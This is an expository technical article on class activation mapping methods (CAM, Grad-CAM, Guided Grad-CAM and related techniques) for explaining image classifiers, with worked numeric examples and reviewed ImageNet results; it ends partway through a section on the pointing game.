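# CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM: explaining image models from their last layers

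## What these methods compute, and the terms needed

Class activation mapping is a family of techniques for explaining the output of neural networks that recognise images. If a network labels a photograph "dog", these techniques produce a heatmap, a coloured overlay whose bright areas mark the parts of the photograph that raised the network's score for "dog". Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced the first technique, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), in 2015, for networks whose last layers have a particular structure. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues extended the idea to a much wider range of networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), Draelos and Carin argued that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights places the network did not use, and proposed HiResCAM as a replacement. All three methods score the positions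 in a late layer, where the image has shrunk to a small grid, and enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a trained model, an image and a class, and returns a number for every input value. Draelos and Carin ask for a map of the same shape as the image, with values between 0 and 1, in which higher values mark regions that increase the model's score for the class. The result applies to one model and one image. It does not show which features are informative in general for recognizing, for example, dogs, because a model can predict from only some of the informative features, or from features that are useless outside its training data.

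### From pixels to a score

The networks these methods explain are mostly convolutional neural networks. An image enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes through a sequence of layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters over its input. Each filter is a block of weights, numbers set during training. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the pattern in the filter. The results of one filter across all positions form a grid called a feature map, and each number in it is an activation. A layer has one feature map, or channel, for each filter. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the layer. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

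Pooling layers shrink the grids. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small block, typically two by two, and average pooling takes the mean. Global average pooling replaces a whole feature map with the mean of its cells.

For example, VGG-16, a 2014 network with sixteen layers of weights, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Four max-pooling layers each halve the side, to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. The last convolutional layer outputs 512 feature maps of 14 by 14. A cell is one position in that grid, shared by all the channels, so the layer has 196 cells with 512 activations in each. The centres of neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart in the original image, a distance called the stride. A cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, is much wider than the stride, so the receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap.

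The head consists of the layers between the chosen feature maps and the output. In VGG-16, these are one more max pooling layer and three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The head outputs 1,000 scores, or logits, one for each class. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, but Selvaraju and colleagues explain the score before the softmax. A class's probability can rise merely because another class's score fell, while its score doesn't depend on the other scores.

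As a small example, suppose a layer has two channels and four cells, and its feature maps for an image are A1 = [[3,1],[0,2]] and A2 = [[0,2],[1,1]]. The top-left cell has an activation of 3 in the first channel and 0 in the second.

### Gradients, and why they need multiplying

The gradient of a score is a set of rates, one for each activation (or pixel value), that measure how fast the score changes as that value changes. If the rate at some activation is 2, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation computes all the rates in one backward pass from the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write each rate as a sum over all the paths from that unit to the score. Each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions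 along it. The slope of a ReLU is one where its input is positive and zero where its input is negative, so a path contributes to the sum only if every ReLU along it has a positive input.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes with an input, which differs from how much that input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an investor's capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which makes the second investment look far more important. But if the investor puts 100 into the first and 5 into the second, the first contributes 105 of the final 155 and the second only 50. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives these contributions. For the same reason, the methods in the CAM family multiply a weight by an activation instead of displaying the gradient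 alone.

### Stopping at the pixels or at a late layer

Draelos and Carin sort gradient explanations by where the backward sweep ends. Input-level methods continue through every layer to the pixels:

- A saliency map displays the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, which discards the difference between evidence for the class and evidence against it.
- Guided Backpropagation differs from a saliency map only at the ReLUs, where it blocks negative gradients as well as shut paths.
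- Gradient times Input keeps the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by the pixel's value.

Output-level methods, such as CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, stop at a late layer, build a small map there and enlarge it. The rationale is that a convolutional network roughly preserves the layout of the image.

One reason for stopping early is to get class-specific maps, which change when the user asks about a different class. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation yields nearly identical pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer", while Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". The pixel gradients of two class scores do differ mathematically, but Draelos and Carin complain that input-level maps look so much like white noise that the difference disappears in practice.

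Another reason is that Grad-CAM takes less computation than some other methods. Selvaraju and colleagues report that it needs one forward pass and only a partial backward pass, and is typically an order of magnitude more efficient than methods that cover or crop parts of the image and classify the result each time. Compared with input-level gradients, it saves only a fraction of a pass, because a saliency map also needs just one forward and one backward pass.

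The drawback of these methods is low resolution. A 14 by 14 grid is too coarse to separate a cat's stripes from its ears. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) attributes the missing detail in Grad-CAM's maps to the low-resolution gradients used to compute them.

### Where the noise comes from

Draelos and Carin's main reason is that pixel maps are noisy, which they attribute to shattered gradients. The term comes from Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, who studied in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) how a network's gradient varies from one input to the next. They built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLUs in each layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifts like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients, but with 24 layers it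 is hard to tell from white noise.

They explain that the number of paths through a network grows with depth much faster than the number open for both of two given inputs, so the two inputs' gradients have less and less in common. In a plain network with standard random weights, the correlation between the gradients halves with every layer, and after ten layers about a thousandth of it is left. In ResNets, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, the correlation falls far more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the depth when the network also normalises and rescales its activations. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

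This result does not fully explain grainy heatmaps, for two reasons. First, the analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Second, it compares gradients across different inputs, while the grain in a heatmap is variation between neighbouring pixels of a single input. The first problem may be less serious, because *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes trained ReLU networks whose gradients change erratically when the image changes imperceptibly. Shattering is still used to explain fragile maps, although *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) offers another view, in which adding noise to a convolutional network's input shifts the attribution map sideways.

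Muzellec and colleagues trace the grain to a different source, downsampling. Max pooling sends the gradient back only to the winning position in each block, which produces a checkerboard. In a ResNet50, the fine-grained part of the gradient rose sharply at each max pooling, and an untrained copy followed a similar trend. Replacing max pooling with average pooling made a clear difference. They also filtered the fine grain out of the gradient and used the rest to predict how the model's output responds to small changes in the image. The prediction error hardly grew, which suggests that the grain carries little information about the model.

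Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that much of the grain is real. They argue that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes depend on individual pixels, and that the gradient reflects this. They trained networks that differed only in how much the ReLU was smoothed, and smoother functions gave smoother gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette. They count Grad-CAM among the methods that produce smoother maps by explaining a simpler stand-in for the network, which loses some accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that training also affects gradients, which are often sharper and sparser in networks trained to withstand deliberately perturbed images.

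Both findings can hold at once, since a network may suffer from pooling artefacts and also depend on single pixels. Either way, stopping at the last feature maps avoids most of the grain. VGG-16 has one max pooling and two ReLU layers between its score and its last feature maps, compared with five max poolings and fifteen ReLU layers between its score and the pixels. How much a late-layer map loses depends on what causes the grain. If the grain is mostly an artefact, the map loses very little. If Mehrpanah and colleagues are right, a smooth map leaves out fine detail that the prediction depended on, and having less noise makes it easier to read but not more accurate.

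### The recipe

The gradient-based members of the family share a procedure in five steps.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Pick a class and compute the gradient of its score with respect to those feature maps.
3. Turn the gradient into weights, multiply each activation by its weight, and add up the products across channels. This gives one number per cell.
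4. Set negative numbers to zero and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

The small grid is the coarse map, and its enlarged version is the heatmap. Leaving out the rescaling and the enlargement, and writing K for the number of channels, the general formula is

map = ReLU(w1 × A1 + w2 × A2 + … + wK × AK).

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, uses essentially this formula as the common form. According to the review, most of the papers differ in how they obtain the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from and how they evaluate the outcome. The weighting rule is the formula that turns gradients or network parameters into weights. CAM takes its weights directly from the classifier and can skip the second step,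 Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, and HiResCAM keeps a separate weight for every cell of every channel.

In the two-channel example, suppose some rule gives the first channel a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 × A1 − A2 = [[6,0],[−1,3]]. The top-left cell supports the class most strongly, the bottom-left cell counts slightly against it, and the two channels cancel in the top-right cell. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, and dividing by the largest value, 6, gives [[1,0],[0,0.5]].

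Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because they are interested in features with a positive influence on the class. They argue that negative values probably belong to other categories in the image, and they report that their maps located objects less well without the ReLU. However, the final map shows zero both for a cell that counted against the class and for one where strong evidence for and against it cancelled out. Rescaling also sets the brightest cell to 1 whenever any cell is positive, so a heatmap for a class with a very low score can look as vivid as one for the highest-scoring class.

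### Completeness and faithfulness

An attribution map has completeness if its values add up to the score, apart from a constant. The investor's 105 and 50 are complete because they sum to 155. Ancona and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients, a pixel method designed to have completeness. It averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image (often all black) to the real one, and its values sum to the difference between the two images' scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a saliency map does not have completeness. Gradient times Input amounts to a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients. For the CAM family, completeness can apply only to the signed map, before the fourth step. In the example, the cells total 8 before the ReLU, 9 after it and 1.5 after rescaling.

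A map is faithful if it shows what the model used, whether or not a person would have used it. Selvaraju and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and expect more faithful explanations to be harder to read, since a fully faithful one would describe the entire model. Draelos and Carin instead want a mathematical proof that the highlighted locations are the ones the model used to compute the score.

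By either standard, a map that looks right to a person can be wrong. Draelos and Carin give the example of a classifier that identifies trains by the tracks. A map that highlights the locomotive will satisfy most viewers, but it misrepresents the model. A faithful map highlights the tracks, and a viewer who didn't know about the shortcut might well blame the explanation method. Gevaert and colleagues point out more generally that an explanation can make sense to people without being true to the model, and that no perfect attribution scores exist to check it against. People can't draw the correct map by hand either, because, as Draelos and Carin remark, anyone who understood a model well enough to outline the regions behind each prediction would not need an explanation method.

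## Reading the map from the classifier's weights: CAM

In one common kind of network, the class score is already a sum of contributions from the cells, so the correct coarse map can be calculated directly from them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built CAM for this kind of network, in which the convolutional layers lead into global average pooling and then a single fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. An earlier design, Network in Network, had used global average pooling to prevent overfitting (fitting the training images too closely). Zhou and colleagues noticed that it also makes it possible to trace a class score back to positions in the image.

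### Swapping the two sums

The fully connected layer receives the mean of each feature map and has one weight for every pair of channel and class. To score a class, it multiplies each channel's mean by the weight for that class and adds up the products. Leaving out a constant that comes up below,

score = w1 × mean(A1) + w2 × mean(A2) + … + wK × mean(AK).

Each mean is itself a sum over the cells, divided by the number of cells, N. The score is therefore a double sum, and the order of addition makes no difference to the result. Adding up the channels first, separately in each cell, gives

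score = (1/N) × the sum over all cells of (w1 × A1 + w2 × A2 + … + wK × AK).

The expression in brackets has one value per cell, and the grid of these values is the CAM. The mean of these values is the score, apart from the constant, so CAM has completeness up to that constant and the factor N. Zhou and colleagues define pooling as a sum, which removes the factor, while Selvaraju and colleagues use a mean.

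Suppose the two feature maps are A1 = [[3,1],[0,2]] and A2 = [[0,2],[1,1]], and a class has weights 2 and 1. The maps' means are 1.5 and 1, so the class score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The CAM is 2 × A1 + A2 = [[6,4],[1,5]]. Its cells add up to 16, so their mean is 16/4 = 4, the same as the score.

A second class uses the same feature maps with different weights. If its weights are −1 and 3, its score is 1.5 and its map is [[−3,5],[3,1]]. The top-left cell is the strongest evidence for the first class but counts against the second. Zhou and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" covers the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

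### The weights are also gradients

Raising one activation in the first channel by 1 raises that channel's mean by 1/N and the score by w1/N. The gradient at every cell of a channel is therefore the channel's class weight divided by the number of cells, as Draelos and Carin derive. In the example, the gradient is 0.5 throughout the first channel and 0.25 throughout the second, so changing the top-left activation of the first channel from 3 to 4 raises the score from 4 to 4.5.

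These rates are the same for every image because every step after the feature maps is linear. A program can read them from the stored weights, so CAM needs one forward pass and no backward pass. The factor 1/N is the same for every cell, so rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes it.

### The bias and the softmax

The fully connected layer usually adds a bias, a constant for each class that does not depend on the image. The bias belongs to no particular cell, and its gradient with respect to every activation is zero, so CAM leaves it out of the map. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made almost no difference to classification. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) keeps it in the score but leaves it out of the map. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) adds the whole bias to every cell, so that the mean of the cells equals the score exactly. With a bias of 0.5,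 the score in the example is 4.5 and Karjauv's grid is [[6.5,4.5],[1.5,5.5]]. Adding the bias does not change the order of the cells, but a large positive bias can raise a negative cell above zero, so that the ReLU no longer removes it.

Oh and Noh point out an ambiguity that can change a CAM much more. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to one channel's weight for every class shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but every CAM gains a multiple of that channel's feature map.

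In the example, adding 3 to both classes' weights for the second channel raises the scores from 4 and 1.5 to 7 and 4.5. The first class's map changes from [[6,4],[1,5]] to [[6,10],[4,8]], and its brightest cell moves from the top left to the top right. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every image can therefore have different CAMs.

Each map still correctly breaks down the score in its own network, but it can't explain the probability alone. The difference between two classes' maps does not have this problem. Here it is [[9,−1],[−2,4]] both before and after the change, so subtracting the maps is a safer way to examine why the network preferred one class to another.

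It is less clear how much the ambiguity matters in trained networks. Oh and Noh trained a second copy of the head with sigmoid outputs, which turn each score into a separate yes-or-no probability, and computed the maps from that copy using only positive weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the gains were small when measured by the share of images with both the right class and a good box around the object. That share rose from 47.69 to 49.44% for a ResNet-50 and from 43.13 to 43.14% for VGG-16.

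### A classifier in every cell

Because the same weights apply in every cell, you can run the classifier on each cell separately and see which class scores highest there. Karjauv did this with five networks trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of whole images correctly, but in 94.3% of images the correct class scored highest in at least one cell overlapping the object's box. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers often misclassify, the figures were 7.2% for whole images and 38.9% for at least one cell anywhere in the image.

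The cell-level test is more lenient, since a single correct cell is enough. Still, Karjauv's explanation that averaging dilutes evidence from small objects is plausible. In a 14 by 14 grid, a single cell with a value of 20 adds only about 0.1 to the score. A CAM can therefore have a bright, well-placed spot for a class that the network ranked low.

Karjauv's experiments also show that a cell's contribution to the CAM can depend on pixels elsewhere in the image. Two of the networks, Swin and MaxViT, use self-attention, which passes information between distant positions. In about 90% of images, the object's class scored highest in at least one of their background cells. When Karjauv covered the object, this fell to between 36 and 38%, so much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object. For the ResNet-50, it fell only from 34.5 to 28.7%. Covering part of an image also makes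 it unusual, which may affect these figures. But even in a convolutional network, the cells have wide, overlapping receptive fields, so the CAM shows only roughly which pixels were responsible for the score, although it gives exactly what each cell added.

### Zhou and colleagues' experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested CAM on three networks from the ImageNet competition, ILSVRC. From AlexNet and VGG, they removed everything after the last convolutional layer, including all the fully connected layers. GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling, but they removed its later layers too, to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of a 7 by 7 one. They added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a softmax layer to each network. Then they continued training on the competition's 1.3 million images, using only the class labels.

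Classification became somewhat worse. The table gives error rates in percent on the validation set.

| Network | Top-1 classification error, original | Top-1 classification error, pooled head | Top-5 localisation error, pooled head |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 52.16 |
| AlexNet with two more convolutional layers | – | 44.9 | 49.53 |
| VGG | 31.2 | 33.4 | 45.14 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 43.00 |

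Zhou and colleagues describe the usual loss in accuracy as 1 to 2%. That fits the top-5 errors, where a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. VGG's top-5 error, for instance, rose from 11.4 to 12.2%. The top-1 losses were larger.

To turn a heatmap into a box, they kept the regions above 20% of its maximum and drew the tightest box around the largest connected region. In the small example, 20% of the maximum is 1.2. The cells with values 6, 4 and 5 are above this threshold, and the tightest box around them covers the whole grid, including the removed cell. The top-5 localisation error allows one box for each of the five highest-scoring classes. An answer counts as correct if the class is right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.

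On the ILSVRC test set, the modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1% without being trained on boxes, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with them. This comparison, which appears in the paper's abstract, favours CAM for two reasons. First, the 37.1% depended on a special rule that selected a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes, and a loose box for the third. Zhou and colleagues adopted the rule because it helped on the validation set, where the true boxes are known. With the ordinary rule, the error was 42.9%. Second, AlexNet was an older and weaker network. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%.

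Zhou and colleagues also tested CAM on photographs of 200 bird species. They left their modified GoogLeNet unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its pooled features, which is enough to compute a CAM for the new classes. The boxes derived from these CAMs overlapped the true boxes sufficiently in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to these boxes and reclassifying them raised accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% when people drew the boxes.

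Later work makes the localisation results look less impressive. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that a fixed threshold such as 20% is misleading, because the best value depends on the data and the network. They used each method's best threshold and tuned every method on the same small set of images with boxes. Averaged over three networks, CAM drew a good box in 63.5% of ImageNet images when given the right class. A blob placed at the centre of every image, with no learning and regardless of what the image showed, scored 52.5%. However, five later methods designed to improve on CAM gained at most 0.3 points on ImageNet.

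Localisation has clearly improved since CAM. In *TriLite*, Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) report a top-5 localisation accuracy of 75.6% on ImageNet, compared with 54.9% for CAM on VGG-16. They use a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and train a small module on top of it to separate the object from the background. But a different branch of the model does the classifying, so the map no longer breaks down the class score, which is what makes CAM an explanation. It remains open whether finding objects is a fair test of an explanation.

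### Average or max pooling

Objects can also be localised with other kinds of pooling. *Global Weighted Average Pooling Bridges Pixel-level Localization and Image-level Classification* (2018) recounts that Oquab and colleagues had earlier used global max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each feature map. Others used log-sum-exp, an adjustable function whose value lies between the average and the maximum.

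Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of their modified GoogLeNet, one with average pooling and one with max pooling. Their top-1 classification errors were nearly the same, at 35.0% and 35.6% respectively, but the version with average pooling localised objects better. Its top-5 localisation error on the validation set was 43.00%, compared with 45.26% for max pooling.

They explain that averaging encourages a network to find every distinctive part of an object, because each low activation lowers the mean. The maximum depends only on the highest activation, so low activations elsewhere don't affect it. In the example, max pooling would reduce the feature maps to 3 and 2 and give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. Only the top two cells contribute, so training would send no gradient through the other two.

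The result fits this account, but a gap of about two points between two networks is modest support. Average pooling also does not guarantee that the map covers the whole object. Zhou and colleagues' maps highlight the head of a hen and the plates of a barbell, and Sabaghi and Oramas still describe partial coverage as an unsolved problem.

### Which networks qualify

Draelos and Carin list ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet as networks that already have the required head, so users can compute a CAM without changing or retraining them. Karjauv describes average pooling followed by a linear layer as widespread in modern classifiers. Some researchers choose this head because it lets them compute a CAM. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025), a paper on classifying microscope slides cut into tiles, gives CAM as the primary reason for using average pooling in both its convolutional network and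 its transformer.

*NObSP* (2026) builds a related kind of map. It requires only that the layer from the pooled features to the outputs be linear, and claims that virtually all classification architectures meet this requirement. VGG is an exception, because it has ReLUs between its three fully connected layers and no global average pooling. Karjauv notes that with a nonlinear head, one can still classify each cell separately, but the results no longer average to the image's score.

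A VGG user who wants a CAM must therefore replace the head and retrain the network. This takes time and reduces accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the modified network's top-1 error is about three percentage points higher than that of a standard pretrained VGG-16. The new head also ignores position because it takes the mean of each feature map, whereas VGG's first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position and can treat a pattern at the top of the image differently from the same pattern at the bottom. The resulting map explains how the modified network classified an image, rather than how the original VGG did.

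## Averaging the gradient over each feature map: Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) to explain a network such as VGG-16 without replacing its head. It takes its feature-map weights from the gradient instead of the classifier's last layer. Backpropagation can compute the gradient through any differentiable head, so the network needs no new layers or training and keeps its accuracy. The method also works for outputs other than class scores, and Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to networks that caption images or answer questions about them.

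### From gradients to one weight per channel

Grad-CAM starts with a forward pass and keeps the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, after their ReLU. The program then sets the gradient at the output to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class, and backpropagates as far as those feature maps. This gives each channel a grid of gradients with the same shape as its feature map. Writing G1 for the first channel's grid, the weight of each channel is the mean of its grid:

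a1 = mean(G1), a2 = mean(G2), …, aK = mean(GK).

These weights go into the family's general formula for the coarse map:

map = ReLU(a1 × A1 + a2 × A2 + … + aK × AK).

In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, averaging turns 100,352 gradients into 512 weights.

If every cell of a feature map rises by the same small amount, the score changes by that amount times the sum of the channel's gradients, which is N times their mean. Because Grad-CAM uses this mean as the channel's weight, a channel gets a large positive weight if making its activations slightly stronger everywhere in the image would raise the score a lot.

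Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a partial linearization of the head, meaning that a weighted sum using them approximates the head near the image's own activations. The head of VGG-16 contains ReLUs and max pooling, so its gradients, and therefore the Grad-CAM weights, vary from image to image, unlike CAM's weights.

The weights can be informative on their own. Selvaraju and colleagues combined them with a technique by Bau and colleagues that names each channel after the concept it detects. When a place-recognition VGG-16 labelled a photograph "bookstore", the channels with the highest weights had names such as "book" and "shelf", and those with the lowest had names such as "sky", "road", "water" and "car".

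### The reasons for each choice

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaning and position. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers lose the positions of those features.

They checked the other choices by measuring the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet.

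| Variant | Top-1 localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65 |
| Largest gradient in each channel instead of the mean | 59.96 |
| Absolute value of each gradient before averaging | 58.19 |
| No ReLU on the weighted sum | 74.98 |

Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the mean works better than the maximum because it is less sensitive to noise, but a difference of 0.31 points is weak evidence for this. Draelos and Carin think the average pooling in CAM probably motivated the averaging.

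Taking absolute values lowered the error, although it treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signs because the maps looked slightly worse without them, and because most ImageNet images contain only one class, so a method can do well on them without telling classes apart.

The ReLU, which is meant to remove evidence for other classes in the image, made by far the largest difference, though the size of the effect may depend on how Selvaraju and colleagues rescaled the maps. A box around the cells above some fraction of the maximum would exclude negative cells even without the ReLU. But if a map with values from −5 to 5 is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a value of 0 becomes 0.5, and the box can spread over areas that contributed nothing. The result shows that the ReLU helps with drawing boxes, but it doesn't show that the negative values are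 uninformative.

### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM for a pooled head

As the derivation of CAM's gradients showed, the gradient at every cell of channel k is wk/N in a network with a pooled head. Grad-CAM averages these N equal gradients, so ak = wk/N. The weighted sum is therefore the CAM divided by N, and rescaling removes this factor.

The only remaining difference is the ReLU, which Zhou and colleagues' definition of CAM does not include. In the two-channel example with class weights 2 and 1, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.25 at every position, and Grad-CAM gives 0.5 × A1 + 0.25 × A2 = [[1.5,1],[0.25,1.25]]. This is a quarter of the CAM, [[6,4],[1,5]], so both give the same heatmap once rescaled.

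Selvaraju and colleagues list the same localisation errors for CAM and Grad-CAM on GoogLeNet, 60.09% for top-1 and 49.34% for top-5. Zhou and colleagues had already published these figures for CAM, using a different threshold for the boxes. The match to two decimals suggests that Selvaraju and colleagues relied on the proof and reused the figures rather than measuring them again.

### A head whose weights differ by position

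Now suppose that the head has no pooling. It puts all the activations into one long list and passes them to a single fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of every channel. The gradient at each activation is then simply its weight. Let the gradients for some class be

G1 = [[2,−1],[0,−1]] and G2 = [[0,1],[1,2]],

with the same feature maps as before, A1 = [[3,1],[0,2]] and A2 = [[0,2],[1,1]].

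The mean of G1 is (2 − 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0, and the mean of G2 is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. The map is therefore

0 × A1 + 1 × A2 = [[0,2],[1,1]].

No values are negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the Grad-CAM map is just the second feature map. The first channel contributes nothing because its gradients average to zero, even though raising its top-left activation from 3 to 4 would raise the score by 2.

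### Guided Grad-CAM

The coarse map misses details such as a cat's stripes. To add them, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells, and multiply it pixel by pixel by the Guided Backpropagation picture for the same class. They call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

Guided Backpropagation comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, and changes how the gradient passes back through a ReLU. Suppose four ReLUs received inputs of 3, 2, −1 and −2 in the forward pass, and the backward pass brings them gradients of 2, −1, 4 and −3:

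- Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient where the input was negative and passes on 2, −1, 0 and 0.
- Deconvolution, an older method, blocks negative gradients whatever the input was and passes on 2, 0, 4 and 0.
- Guided Backpropagation applies both rules and passes on 2, 0, 0 and 0.

Blocking negative gradients leaves out units that lower the output under study. This makes the pictures cleaner, but Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a true gradient.

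In the photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" removes the dog and leaves the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. Selvaraju and colleagues see this as combining the strengths of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. But the Guided Backpropagation pictures for the two animals' classes are nearly identical, so almost everything class-specific in the product comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map. Sharp stripes in the picture are therefore weak evidence that the network used the stripes to recognise a tiger cat. Draelos and Carin also cite research showing that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that Guided Grad-CAM produces convincing pictures even for networks with randomised weights.

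Selvaraju and colleagues also tried computing Grad-CAM's channel weights with the modified rules. The guided rule lowered the localisation error slightly, from 59.65 to 59.14%, but the maps separated the classes less well. The deconvolution rule raised the error to 83.95%. They take this increase as a sign that negative gradients carry information about the class.

### Negating the gradients

Another variant highlights the regions that count against a class. It reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging, which reverses the sign of the whole weighted sum. The ReLU then keeps only the cells that were negative in the original sum. In the CAM example, the signed map for the second class was [[−3,5],[3,1]]. Up to a common factor of 1/4, Grad-CAM gives [[0,5],[3,1]] for this class and the negated version gives [[3,0],[0,0]].

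Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation and claim that removing the content of the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class. A user could check this by covering those regions and recomputing the score, but they only illustrate the idea with the cat and dog photograph.

The counterfactual variant also depends on the averaged weights. In the example with position-dependent weights, the weighted sum has no negative cells, so the counterfactual map is empty, even though raising the first channel's top-right activation would lower the score.

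### Locating objects in ImageNet

The original experiments used AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which date from 2012 to 2014. In the main localisation test, Selvaraju and colleagues ran an unmodified VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set. They drew boxes as Zhou and colleagues had, but with a threshold of 15% of the maximum instead of 20%. The table gives the errors in percent. Grad-CAM's error is lower here than in the tests of design choices above, apparently because the number of crops per image differed.

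| Method | Top-1 classification | Top-5 classification | Top-1 localisation | Top-5 localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.38 | 10.89 | 56.51 | 46.41 |
| CAM, with a replaced head | 33.40 | 12.20 | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| Pixel gradients | 30.38 | 10.89 | 61.12 | 51.46 |

Grad-CAM did better than CAM on the top-1 measure and worse on the top-5 measure. Both measures require the right class, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage because it uses the unmodified network, which classifies better than the one modified for CAM. Dividing by the share of images classified correctly removes most of this advantage. On the top-1 measure with Grad-CAM, 69.62% of images had the right class and 43.49% had both the right class and a good box, so 62.5% of the correctly classified images had a good box. For CAM, the share was 64.3%. On the top-5 measure, the shares were 60.1% for Grad-CAM and 62.5% for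 CAM.

CAM therefore produced slightly better boxes when the predicted class was correct. Part of that gap could come from the different thresholds. Grad-CAM's main benefit here was achieving similar localisation without changing the network. Newer methods now localise objects far better than either CAM or Grad-CAM.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to train a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The training method, by Kolesnikov and Lampert, starts from rough object locations and expands them towards the objects' edges. Replacing CAM with Grad-CAM as the source of these locations raised the overlap with the true segments from 44.6 to 49.6% on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. In one photograph of two people, however, the network segmented only their faces, probably because the faces mattered most to the classifier. It also missed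 thin bicycles, which a 14 by 14 grid can hardly represent.

### The pointing game

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP). *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method, which passes probabilities instead of gradients back through the network. The chosen output starts with a probability of 1. Each unit divides its probability only among inputs with positive weights, in proportion to activation times weight. If a unit has two inputs with activations of 3 and 1 and equal positive weights, the first gets three quarters of the unit's probability.

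To make the map more class-specific, Zhang and colleagues subtract a second map. For "elephant", the second map comes from a "non-elephant" unit, which they create by reversing the signs of the output unit's weights. In a photograph with an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map produced by the subtraction highlighted the elephant more clearly.

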